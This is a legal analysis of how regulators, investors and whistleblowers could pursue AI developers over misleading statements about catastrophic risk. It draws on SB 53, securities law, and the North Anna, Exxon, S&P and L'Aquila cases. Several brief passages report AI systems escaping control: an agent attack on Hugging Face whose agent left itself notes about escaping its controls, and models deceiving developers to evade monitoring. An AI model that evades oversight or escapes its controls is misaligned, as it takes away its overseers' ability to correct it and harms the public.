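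The law can apply to statements that don't describe a product. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court let a resident sue over claims Nike made in press releases and letters about working conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. OpenAI's assurances are similar because they describe how the company runs its experiments, which customers never see.

The state could still use SB 53's ban on false statements indirectly, through the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits business practices that violate almost any other statute. But the ban's good-faith exception would probably still apply, so the state has an easier case if it argues only that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive.

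An Unfair Competition Law claim based on SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk would be more useful against a smaller frontier developer than a large one, because smaller developers owe no penalty under SB 53. The Attorney General could ask for both a penalty and a court order under the Unfair Competition Law.

Suing under the older Unfair Competition Law also avoids a dispute about whether the assurances concerned catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, the state would have to show that a false statement was about managing catastrophic risk, and the Hugging Face attack did far less harm than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting incidents. That threshold is separate from the ban on false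 statements, and a false statement about containment could break the ban even if no one was hurt.

Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, which the company had originally opposed.

### What a court could order

The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million. The state is seeking the penalty from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so it would need to prove at least 200 violations against each to reach a total of $1 million.

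The total depends on how a court counts violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The court approved a count of about 240,000 violations at $1,250 each, based largely on how many times the company had distributed its materials. A court that counted OpenAI's assurances similarly could impose a penalty far above $1 million, while one that counted each misleading document once might impose only a few thousand dollars.

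California could have sought more in penalties under its False Advertising Law, which the caption of the OpenAI complaint does not cite. That law carries its own penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, which a court can add to the penalty under the Unfair Competition Law. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Restitution, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against Hyundai and Kia, cites both laws. The False Advertising Law requires proof that the company knew, or should have known with reasonable care, that its statement was misleading, which would be harder to establish without internal records.

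The state also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. Restitution will be hard to calculate, since few customers are likely to have paid for ChatGPT because of what OpenAI said about its test sandboxes. It would not cover Hugging Face's costs, because restitution returns money the defendant took in, and the money Hugging Face lost did not go to OpenAI.

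A court order may matter more to OpenAI than a monetary penalty. SB 53 provides only for a penalty, but under the Unfair Competition Law a judge can order a company to stop misleading the public. The nuisance claim could also support an order to change how OpenAI tests its models. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the community shares, and the state can prove one without showing that any statement was false. The state could therefore lose its deception claims and still obtain an order for new safeguards. Such an order would bind OpenAI for longer than a voluntary measure might. Headwaters Wire reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI announced on September 25 that it was pausing training of its most capable models and ended the pause on October 1.

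### Florida's theory of deception

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over harms to ChatGPT's users. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company, played down the product's dangerous errors and falsely assured users that it was safe. The suit's ten counts include four of deceptive and unfair trade practices and one of fraudulent misrepresentation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*.

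The warnings support a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation because they help show that OpenAI knew its assurances were false. Florida's trade practices law doesn't require such knowledge, but the warnings are still evidence that what users were told was inaccurate. The same reasoning could apply to catastrophic risk if a developer told the public that a model was safe after its safety staff had warned that it was dangerous.

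Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable, whereas SB 53's penalties apply only to companies. Personal liability might make executives think harder before they approve a statement.

Florida's case would still be easier to prove than one about catastrophic risk, because the harms it describes have happened and a court can read each victim's conversations with ChatGPT.

### Warnings as evidence against the company

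LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that, four days before California sued, advocacy groups used the Unfair Competition Law to ask a court to halt further development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The plaintiffs include Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the Alliance for Secure AI.

The plaintiffs' case depends on the companies' warnings about AI being true. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes warnings by company leaders at length and comments that "Defendants are not wrong." It cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The plaintiffs use these warnings to argue that the companies understand the danger, have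 no realistic plan to prevent it and continue anyway.

Some of the quotations in the complaint are weak evidence about a model that a company is building in 2026. They include remarks that Altman made in 2015 and Elon Musk's 2014 comparison of AI to "summoning the demon". A statement about AI in general also doesn't show that a particular experiment is unreasonably dangerous. The July attack and later incidents are better evidence for the groups, because they show that developers have lost control of their models.

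The groups must also show that they have a right to sue. Since a 2004 ballot measure, private plaintiffs under California's Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The California Supreme Court ruled in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organization can meet this test if it diverted staff time to respond to a threat to its mission, and not merely to prepare a lawsuit. Even if the groups pass this test, a judge may doubt that a court should decide whether an entire industry must stop.

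Their suit could discourage honest warnings even if it fails. If the fictional developer published its best estimate, an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, a group that wanted to stop the company could quote the figure as an admission that the company knew of the danger. Publishing 2 percent instead would be less damaging, but the company's lawyers would have to weigh that advantage against the risk that a state would later obtain the 8 percent figure and call the published one deceptive.

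### What investors can sue for

Investors can sue over false or misleading statements under both section 11 of the Securities Act and Rule 10b-5, but the two provisions cover different statements and require different proof.

Rule 10b-5 covers statements made in connection with buying or selling securities, even if they aren't in a financial filing. In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), a federal appeals court applied the rule to a mining company's press release that played down a rich ore discovery, because investors could be expected to rely on the release. A publicly traded AI developer's system card or risk report could fall under the rule for the same reason.

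An investor who sues under Rule 10b-5 must have bought or sold the security. Someone who only held on to shares because of a false reassurance has no claim, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975). The investor must also prove scienter, reliance on the statement and a loss that the falsehood caused. Before the investor can demand internal documents, the complaint must set out facts that make scienter at least as plausible as any innocent explanation. This is a serious obstacle to a claim that a company shaded its risk estimate, because the crucial fact is what the company privately estimated.

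Section 11 covers only the registration statement, which includes the prospectus. The company is liable for a material falsehood in it even if nobody there was at fault. Its directors and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care. An investor can sue without having read the document. But the Supreme Court held in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023) that the investor must own shares that came from that offering. Once insiders start selling other shares on the same market, most investors can't trace their shares to the offering.

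Suppose the fictional developer sells shares for $100 each. Its prospectus states that all its assessors put the risk at 5 percent or below, when three actually gave higher figures. A year later the assessors' real answers leak, and the share price falls to $70. An investor who bought in the offering and sells at $70 can claim up to $30 a share under section 11. If the company proves that $10 of the fall came from a general drop in the market, the investor recovers $20 a share. Under Rule 10b-5, the investor would have to prove that the leak caused the loss, and that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it. If the leak left the share price unchanged, the investor would probably recover nothing under either rule.

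Section 11 helps investors much less when a prospectus gives an estimate rather than a factual claim, because under *Omnicare* they must then prove what the company believed or left out.

| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 | Unfair Competition Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Those connected with buying or selling securities | The registration statement | Business statements likely to deceive the public |
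| Who can sue | Investors who bought or sold; the SEC | Investors who can trace their shares to the offering | The Attorney General and some local prosecutors; private plaintiffs who lost money or property |
| Mental state | Knowledge or recklessness | None for the company; directors and banks can prove reasonable care | None |
| Proof of loss | Private investors must prove that the falsehood caused it | The company can prove that something else caused it | Not required of the Attorney General |
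| Main remedy | Damages for investors; penalties in SEC cases | Damages based on the fall from the price paid | Court orders, restitution, and penalties in public cases |

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has an easier task than private investors because it doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on a statement or lost money. Under section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, it can also bring a case over careless falsehoods that a company used to sell securities.

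### Anthropic's prospectus

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its prospectus became subject to section 11. The prospectus warns strongly of catastrophe. In a November 10 amendment, which the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint quotes, Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic AI incident could cause so much harm that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. An investor would struggle to argue that Anthropic had hidden the possibility of disaster.

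SEC rules require a company's prospectus to describe the material factors that make its shares risky, but they don't require probabilities, even for a disaster. A company can therefore comply by listing many dangers, without publishing an estimate that it could be accused of skewing. The banks selling the shares can be liable too, so they have a reason to check the list. But they also have a reason to add warnings, since an extra warning rarely gets them sued. Readers learn that many things could go wrong, but not which ones the company considers likely.

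Anthropic faces more legal risk when it describes specific events, such as security incidents, or says whether it has followed its own policies. Records can disprove those statements, and section 11 does not excuse an honest mistake. A court would judge the registration statement as it read when it took effect, so Anthropic's earlier statement that it might soon meet its threshold for AI-accelerated research would matter mainly as background to the amended version. No public evidence shows that the final prospectus contained a material falsehood.

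These claims also have deadlines. Investors must sue under section 11 within a year of when they discovered, or should have discovered, the falsehood, and within three years of the offering. If a catastrophe in 2030 revealed that Anthropic had misdescribed its safeguards in 2026, a section 11 claim would be too late. Investors can sue under Rule 10b-5 up to five years after the violation.

### Cases about what AI can do

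The SEC's early AI cases have been about companies exaggerating what their AI could do or how they used it, rather than hiding its dangers. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 for overstating how they used AI. In January 2025, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold AI software for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto claimed that its product eliminated the need for human order-takers, but most orders still needed human help. It also failed to disclose that the version it first sold relied on another company's technology. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because Presto was short of money.

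In April 2025, prosecutors brought criminal charges on similar grounds against Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate. They accused him of raising more than $40 million with false claims that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the indictment, workers in the Philippines and elsewhere made the purchases by hand, and the automation rate was effectively zero.

Cases about exaggerated AI abilities are easier to prove than cases about understated danger. An investigator can count how many orders needed human help, but there is no similar count for catastrophes that have not happened. A false claim about ability also gives investors a direct reason to buy, whereas many may take little notice of a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk.

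These precedents may apply more directly to developers that exaggerate danger. A company that falsely told investors its model could design a weapon beyond any expert's ability would be overstating the model's abilities as well as its danger. The SEC could treat that claim much like Presto's claim about drive-through orders, using test results as evidence.

### What companies tell investors about AI risks

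More companies now mention AI risks to investors, but often in general terms. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US-listed companies for passages on AI, then read a selection closely. The share of companies that mentioned an AI risk rose from 4 percent in 2020 to over 43 percent in 2024.

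The companies wrote most often about legal and competitive risks, such as new regulations or rivals with better AI. They mentioned wider dangers, including cyberattacks and fraud, more often over time, but many passages were generic or gave little detail about how the company was reducing the risk. The study measured what companies disclosed, so it can't show how many disclosures were accurate. A rise from 4 to 43 percent could mean that companies had become more candid, that more of them used AI, or that their lawyers had copied a now-standard warning.

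Generic warnings also make it harder for investors to compare companies. A retailer that uses a chatbot and a developer that trains frontier models can both write that AI "may cause harm", though the possible harms differ greatly.

### People who own no shares

Securities law protects people outside the market only indirectly. If a developer lied in its prospectus about a safeguard and the model then helped someone start a pandemic, shareholders could sue for the fall in the share price, but the victims' families could not unless they had also bought shares and lost money on them. To sue over the deaths, the families would have to bring a different kind of case, such as a negligence suit, in which they would have to show that the company's carelessness contributed to the deaths.

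Even a successful investor suit may do little to deter the company from endangering others. The company or its insurers usually pay the damages, so current shareholders bear much of the cost of compensating people who bought shares at an inflated price. The amount depends on how far the share price fell, not on how many people died. A false statement about a danger almost entirely to people other than investors could therefore lead to a small payment, especially if investors expect the company to avoid paying for the harm.

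The public still gains something from the rules. Anyone can read a prospectus, and a company has a financial reason to be careful with the facts in it. Journalists, officials and rival researchers can compare those facts with what the company says in its system cards. The advocacy groups quoted Anthropic's prospectus in court within days of its amendment. The SEC can also act without waiting for an investor to lose money. But its job is to protect investors and markets, so it has less reason to pursue a falsehood that matters greatly to the public but barely affects the value of the shares.

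## Penalties for statements about uncertain danger in other fields

No court has ruled on an AI developer's estimate of catastrophic risk, but courts have judged statements about other dangers that nobody could measure exactly. Authorities won a case about a geological fault at a nuclear site, lost one about future limits on carbon emissions, and received more than a billion dollars to settle one about defaults on home loans. In a fourth case, about an earthquake in Italy, a court convicted seven people, but appeal courts upheld only one of the convictions.

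### The fault at North Anna

In the late 1960s the Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) sought federal licenses to build a nuclear plant at North Anna, Virginia. VEPCO did not tell its regulator about faulting at the site, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Virginia Electric & Power Company v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978). A fault is a fracture along which rock has moved, and further movement could damage a reactor.

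In 1975 a licensing board found that VEPCO had made 12 false statements between 1968 and 1973, and fined it $60,000. The penalties were the most severe in the board's 13-year history (*VEPCO at Fault*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). After appeals within the agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a final order that covered seven statements and reduced the fine to $32,500, about $190,000 in today's money.

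The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the order in *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978). All sides agreed that the company believed its statements when it made them.

The company lost because the Atomic Energy Act penalizes "any material false statement" in a license application, and the Commission interpreted those words strictly. It held that a company could violate the act without knowing its statement was false, and that silence about an issue of major importance to a licensing decision could count as a false statement. Information was material if a reasonable member of the Commission's staff should consider it in doing their job. The court accepted this reading because Congress had told the Commission to protect public health and safety.

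The fault did not threaten the plant. In a separate case about the site's safety, studies of weathered rock proved "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the fault was not "capable", meaning roughly that it had not moved in the recent geological past (summarized in Environmental Law Reporter, 1976). VEPCO still had to pay, because the regulator's staff had needed the information to reach that conclusion. Under a rule like this, a developer that hid a failed safety test could not defend itself by showing that its model was safe.

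The Commission was more lenient about expert judgment. It cleared VEPCO of two charges over a consultant's opinion because the consultant sincerely held it and had investigated properly. An environmental group worried that this would exempt all expert opinions from penalties. The Fourth Circuit replied that nothing in the record suggested the Commission would excuse a company that submitted an opinion "not genuinely held". The court did not have to decide such a case, but its remark would cover an AI developer that gave a regulator a deliberately skewed estimate.

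Federal prosecutors also considered charging VEPCO under section 1001, the criminal law against knowingly false statements to the government. A Justice Department memorandum of May 1977 recommended against it. Everyone agreed that VEPCO had believed its own statements, so a prosecutor could hardly have proved that it knew they were false.

### Complete and accurate

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a broader rule, 10 CFR 50.9, in 1987. The rule requires information that a nuclear company gives the Commission, or must keep under the Commission's rules, to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". While drafting it, the Commission also described when it would still use the phrase "material false statement". The Commission can now penalize a company for an incomplete report without calling the report false.

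Requiring reports to be "complete" makes shading much easier to punish. Suppose the fictional developer had to report to such a regulator and submitted only the 2 percent estimate. The report would be incomplete, because a reasonable staff member would want to know that the other four assessors gave higher figures. The regulator would not have to prove that the company believed 8 percent or that 2 percent was wrong.

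The rule also requires a company to notify the Commission, unprompted, within two working days if it identifies information as having significant implications for public health and safety. A company breaks this part only if it has itself recognized the information as significant. A company that avoids drawing a conclusion therefore has less to report, a gap like the one SB 53 leaves for a developer that never combines its assessors' answers.

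The Commission's rule does not cover what a nuclear company tells the public. The rule's closest counterpart in SB 53 is the duty to send the state confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements in those summaries, but it has no general requirement that they be complete.

### ExxonMobil's two carbon costs

In 2013 investors asked ExxonMobil how it was preparing for laws that would restrict carbon emissions. Two groups withdrew proposals for a shareholder vote after Exxon agreed to tell investors more, and Exxon published two reports in March 2014. It said it used a "proxy cost of carbon", an assumed charge per ton of emissions that represented every climate policy governments might adopt. In developed countries the charge would approach $60 a ton by 2030 and $80 by 2040. According to the law firm White & Case (2019), Exxon said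 it applied an escalating proxy cost "rigorously and consistently".

Exxon's confidential planning guide contained two sets of costs. The company used one, the proxy cost, to forecast worldwide demand for oil and gas, and the other, which was generally lower, to estimate what emissions would cost a particular project. In Alberta, Canada, planners sometimes used a figure below the guide's, because the province taxed only part of a project's emissions and at a lower rate. New York's Attorney General argued that investors thought Exxon was applying the published costs to its projects, which made the company look better prepared for climate laws than it was.

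In *People v Exxon Mobil Corp*, New York sued Exxon under the Martin Act (the state's securities fraud law) and a related statute. Neither law requires proof that a company intended to deceive or that any investor relied on its statements, but the state did have to prove that Exxon had misled investors about something material. After the state had spent three and a half years on the case and obtained millions of pages of documents, the trial judge ruled that it had not proved this (Ostrager 2019).

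Ostrager found that the proxy cost and the greenhouse gas cost measured different things and that Exxon had never told investors they were equal. In one of the 2014 reports, Exxon wrote that its businesses had to include greenhouse gas costs "where appropriate" when requesting investment funds. The proxy cost also affected every project indirectly, through the demand forecasts Exxon used to predict the price of oil.

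The judge also doubted that investors cared, writing that no reasonable investor would base a decision on speculative assumptions about costs 20 or 30 years away. The state had promised testimony from investors who said Exxon had misled them, but it called none. Exxon's share price did not rise when the reports came out. One of the state's experts put the higher proxy cost into 27 of Exxon's internal financial models, and the projects still showed an average return of 12.7 percent.

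Rodger Reed, a Wells Fargo analyst whose testimony the state presented, said he had read the reports about a year late and did not recall learning anything new. But a footnote in the ruling weakens the conclusion that nobody was misled. Reed had told clients that Exxon placed a proxy cost "on all its future developments" and was ahead of the curve, so he had apparently understood Exxon's disclosures just as the state said investors would. Ostrager answered that this mistake should not have changed Reed's overall view of the stock. On that reasoning, a company can lawfully mislead a professional reader if he would have valued its shares the same had he known the truth.

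A court filing published by the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2020), which had its own suit against Exxon, criticizes this part of the ruling because Ostrager considered only decisions to buy or sell shares. Shareholders also vote, and Exxon published the reports to persuade some of them to drop proposals for a vote. The objection would be stronger if those shareholders had felt cheated, but Natasha Lamb, a vocal critic of Exxon whose firm had made one of the proposals, testified that the company had acted in good faith and kept to the agreement.

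The case shows how much a defendant gains if its public and private numbers measure different things. The fictional developer's 2 percent and 8 percent are estimates of the same risk, so Exxon's main defense would not help it. But a more careful developer could prepare two figures, such as 2 percent if every safeguard works and 8 percent if some fail, then publish the first and use the second for its own planning. To show deception, the Attorney General would have to prove that readers took the published figure for the company's overall estimate.

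Ostrager's argument about distant costs would be less useful to an AI developer, because a system card usually concerns a model the company is about to release, not one it might build decades later. SB 53 also protects people with more at stake than the value of their shares.

### S&P's promise of objectivity

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, so rating agencies face much the same legal questions as AI developers that publish risk estimates. Quinn Emanuel's *November 2013 Securities Litigation Update* (2013) explains that the agencies had often defeated investors' fraud suits by arguing that ratings were opinions, which could be fraudulent only if the agency did not believe them. So when the federal government sued Standard & Poor's (S&P) in February 2013, it also challenged the agency's public statements about how it produced its ratings.

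The suit concerned collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), investments built from other debts. These CDOs were built largely from bonds backed by risky home loans. The banks that created them paid S&P to rate them. In its published code of practice, S&P promised that this fee "must not be a factor" in its analysis and that no business relationship would affect a rating.

The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* includes a statement of facts, which S&P acknowledged, about what happened inside the company:

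- In 2004 the head of the CDO group wanted an update of S&P's rating model to improve its market share. He resisted changes that he thought would cost it business.
- In July 2005 S&P slowed the release of the new model after an investment bank complained about the results. A manager's report mentioned the bank's comment that S&P would miss "potential business opportunities".
- In January 2007 the team that monitored mortgage bonds discussed a deflating housing bubble. According to the minutes, bonds with lower ratings were "in trouble for 80% of the deals".
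- In February 2007 the team recommended a public warning about bonds from around 30 deals. Five days later, a committee issued warnings for only 11.

S&P kept rating new CDOs without allowing for the downgrades its analysts expected. In July 2007 it announced that it was reviewing 612 classes of mortgage bonds for possible downgrades, and large-scale downgrades followed two days later.

S&P argued that its promises of objectivity were puffery. According to *S&P Loses the First Round Against the DOJ* (Posner, 2013), the judge called this argument "deeply and unavoidably troubling". He found that S&P had made specific claims about its current practices that seemed designed to make people rely on them. S&P had submitted some of these claims to the Securities and Exchange Commission to obtain official status for its ratings, and had made others to Congress to avoid stricter regulation.

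A different court had sided with S&P on similar statements. The law firm Cahill's *Supreme Court Denies Plaintiffs’ Petition for Certiorari in Securities Case Against McGraw-Hill* (2015) reports that in 2012 a federal judge in New York dismissed a suit by shareholders of S&P's parent company, McGraw-Hill, because the statements they challenged were immaterial. The audience may explain part of the difference. Someone who buys shares in a rating agency can treat talk of integrity as corporate boasting, but someone who uses its ratings to choose investments depends on their objectivity.

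S&P had a better argument about the ratings themselves, which was in effect that they were within the reasonable range. Standard & Poor's (2013) pointed out that it had used the same mortgage data as the rest of the market, and that another agency had independently given the same rating to every CDO the government had cited.

A matching rating from a competitor is some evidence that a careful analyst could have reached the same conclusion, but that evidence is weaker if the same banks were paying both agencies. A matching rating also does not show that S&P believed its own. The judge let the government pursue its claim that more than 700 CDO ratings did not reflect S&P's true opinions. He reasoned that if business concerns had affected the whole process, none of the ratings was the "objective assessment of creditworthiness" that S&P presented it as.

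The court made that ruling before the government had to prove its allegations. S&P settled in February 2015 for $1.375 billion, half as a federal penalty and half to 19 states and the District of Columbia. The payment equaled about a year and a half of McGraw Hill's profit, according to Carrier Management (2015). The statute behind the federal suit allows penalties as large as the gain or loss from a violation, so S&P risked a much larger penalty at trial than a developer would under SB 53, which caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

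The Department of Justice announced in *Justice Department and State Partners Secure $1.375 Billion Settlement with S&P* that S&P had admitted facts showing that it "misrepresented itself to investors and the public". S&P did not concede fraud in the agreement, which records no trial or final judgment. Early settlement talks had broken down over the government's reported demand for a $1 billion fine and an admission of wrongdoing, according to Fortune (2013). An admission of fraud could have exposed the company to more private suits. At trial, a jury would have had to weigh some conflicting evidence. After the committee issued fewer warnings than her team had recommended, the head of the team wrote that she was "fine with where we are", but several colleagues recalled that she regularly complained that executives were blocking downgrades to protect the business.

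S&P's promise made the case much easier to bring. Experts could disagree about whether a CDO deserved its rating in early 2007, but a manager's email about market share can be direct evidence that business concerns influenced the analysis. Similarly, if the fictional developer promised that commercial pressure never affects its risk estimates, and a manager then chose 2 percent to avoid delaying a release, the promise would be false even if the risk really was 2 percent.

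### The earthquake in L'Aquila

Small earthquakes had been shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila for months when six scientists and engineers met there on March 31, 2009, with Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, to assess the danger. According to DW's *Italian court clears experts in quake trial*, De Bernardinis told the public that there was "no danger" because the small shocks were relieving seismic pressure. On April 6, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

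The experts were more cautious in private. According to Science Chronicle (2016), they raised the possibility of a major earthquake at the meeting but never treated it as certain. According to the minutes, one of them, Enzo Boschi, called a repeat of the city's great 1703 earthquake unlikely in the short term but impossible to rule out. De Bernardinis gave his interview before the meeting began, so he was not reporting its conclusions.

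Prosecutors charged all seven with manslaughter. They argued that the reassurance had persuaded residents to sleep indoors on the night of the earthquake, as Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal* reports. Unlike in the American cases, the prosecutors had to show that the defendants' carelessness caused deaths, not just that a statement was false or misleading. In October 2012 the trial court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison.

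In his 943 pages of reasons, the trial judge, Marco Billi, faulted the experts for failing to analyze the danger properly. He rejected the view, held by many scientists, that the court had punished them for failing to predict an earthquake. He also criticized their "conscious and uncritical" part in a "media operation" ordered by the head of Civil Protection, according to Physics World. On his theory, an expert who lets officials use his presence to reassure the public shares responsibility for the reassurance, even if he would have worded it more carefully himself.

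The defense argued that nobody had proved a clear causal link between the meeting and the deaths, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. In November 2014 an appeals court cleared the six experts and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to a suspended two-year term. Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals a year later, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court* by the national geophysics institute, INGV. The court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, as Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports.

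The man whose conviction survived had made the most definite claim, that there was "no danger". This was well outside the range of reasonable views, as was the fictional developer's sentence "There is no risk". The experts' own view, that a large earthquake was unlikely but possible, was defensible even though one struck six days later. The final result therefore gives experts less reason to fear punishment for honest uncertainty than the first verdict did.

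Luciano Maiani, the physicist who by then led the government's commission on major risks, resigned in protest the day after the first verdict, and other members left too. International bodies warned that the risk of litigation might deter scientists from advising governments or even from studying seismic risk, according to the Science Media Centre's *Italy quake experts cleared of manslaughter*. The resignations show that some experts would rather give up an official role than risk prosecution. The warning was a prediction, so it isn't evidence of whether the scientists who kept advising became more cautious, more alarming or vaguer.

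The acquittals may not have removed the fear, because the investigation, trial and appeals lasted about five years. Prosecutors had charged people only for reassuring the public, so an adviser who remembered the case would have a reason to exaggerate the danger or decline to comment.

### What the authorities could prove

| Case | What the authorities had to prove | What internal evidence showed | Result |
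|---|---|---|---|
| North Anna | A material falsehood or omission, whatever the company believed | The company believed its statements | $32,500 fine |
| ExxonMobil | A misleading statement that mattered to investors | Two sets of costs, which witnesses said had different purposes | State lost |
| S&P | A scheme to defraud | Business concerns affected models and some decisions on downgrades | $1.375 billion settlement, no verdict |
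| L'Aquila | Carelessness that caused deaths | Experts thought a large earthquake unlikely but possible | Six acquitted, one convicted |

Internal documents were probably decisive only in the S&P case. The Commission could penalize VEPCO for omissions from its application without examining anyone's private beliefs. In L'Aquila, the meeting record helped the scientists because it showed that they had not ruled out a disaster.

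New York lost its case against Exxon despite having far more internal material than most regulators ever get. It could show that Exxon used different numbers in different places, but ten current and former employees gave innocent explanations, and the judge believed all of them. In S&P's case, the documents and testimony included people's reasons for their choices, some of which were about losing business. An investigator who suspects a developer of understating a risk would therefore learn more from one message explaining why a manager preferred an estimate of 2 percent than from a spreadsheet showing that someone else had calculated 8 percent.

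The American authorities did better when they did not have to prove how large the danger was. The Commission fined VEPCO over a fault that turned out to be harmless, and the federal government could challenge S&P's promise of objectivity without proving the correct rating for each CDO. New York's case depended much more on how investors would have valued different assumptions about the distant future.

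None of the four courts had to rule on a company that shaded its figure without having promised anything about how it reached that figure. The S&P case came closest, but S&P settled before a jury could decide what its analysts really thought.

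## Whistleblowers and the proof of what a company believed

A published risk estimate of 2 percent is dishonest if people at the company believed the figure was 8 percent when they published it. Only those people can testify to what they believed, and the company holds the drafts and messages that could support or contradict them.

Investigators can demand files, but they have to know what to ask for. In August 2026, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). A company told to preserve records does not have to hand them over, and California says its own subpoenas later produced little that was new. An employee who can say that the estimate was 8 percent until a particular meeting gives investigators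 a date, a list of people to question and a document to request. New York had millions of pages from Exxon but no insider who said the two sets of carbon costs were meant to deceive.

### Who may report, and to whom

SB 53 added a chapter on whistleblowers to California's Labor Code, starting at section 1107. It mainly protects "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths or injuries from a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and some thefts of model weights. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

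SB 53's whistleblower protections clearly cover the fictional developer's five assessors but may not cover other staff. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, explains that a broad reading could include everyone with some responsibility for information security, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, argue that the protections look too weak as written but that the state could make up for this in how it interprets them.

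A covered employee may report either of two things:

- The developer's work creates a catastrophic risk, and with it a "specific and substantial danger" to the public.
- The developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules, which include the ban on false or misleading statements.

In both cases the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" the report, so an employee with good grounds is protected even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress either.

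Employees who are not covered can use an older law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or to someone at the company with authority over the employee or the problem. A materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk is now a violation of law, so LawAI concludes that every employee can report one. This broader protection is especially useful in cases of shading, because the person who saw the estimate change may be an editor or a product manager who has never assessed a risk.

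A report about a false statement is also easier for the Attorney General to act on than a report about danger. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law. A misleading statement does break the law, so the state can sue over it.

### The anonymous channel and the company's knowledge

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The employee only has to believe in good faith that there is a danger or a violation. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any officer or director whom the report accuses.

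This could help prove what a company believed, even if the employee never contacts the state. Suppose one of the fictional developer's assessors uses the channel to report that the published 2 percent contradicts the company's own estimate of 8 percent. The directors will hear of it within three months. If the company then repeats the 2 percent, it can hardly argue that they didn't know about the higher figure. If the company routes such complaints through its lawyers, attorney-client privilege could keep some of the discussion from investigators, but it would not hide the 8 percent estimate itself.

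An employee takes a risk by using the channel. The company may be able to guess who wrote a report, especially if only a few people have access, and SB 53 does not expressly forbid it from trying to find out. LawAI also found that an employee who reports in good faith but without reasonable cause has used the channel properly, yet has no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes them.

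### If the company retaliates

An employee who sues over retaliation must show that their report was probably a contributing factor in the company's action against them. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This matters because employers rarely admit to firing someone for speaking up.

A court can also issue a temporary order before it decides the case, for instance to stop a dismissal. It must consider how the retaliation might frighten other employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins can recover attorney's fees. SB 53 sets no damages of its own but leaves other state-law remedies available. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticized the law for having neither a proper set of remedies nor a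 deadline for suing. Under the older law, the state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation. LawAI considers this too little to deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and thinks an employee's lawsuit is the more serious threat.

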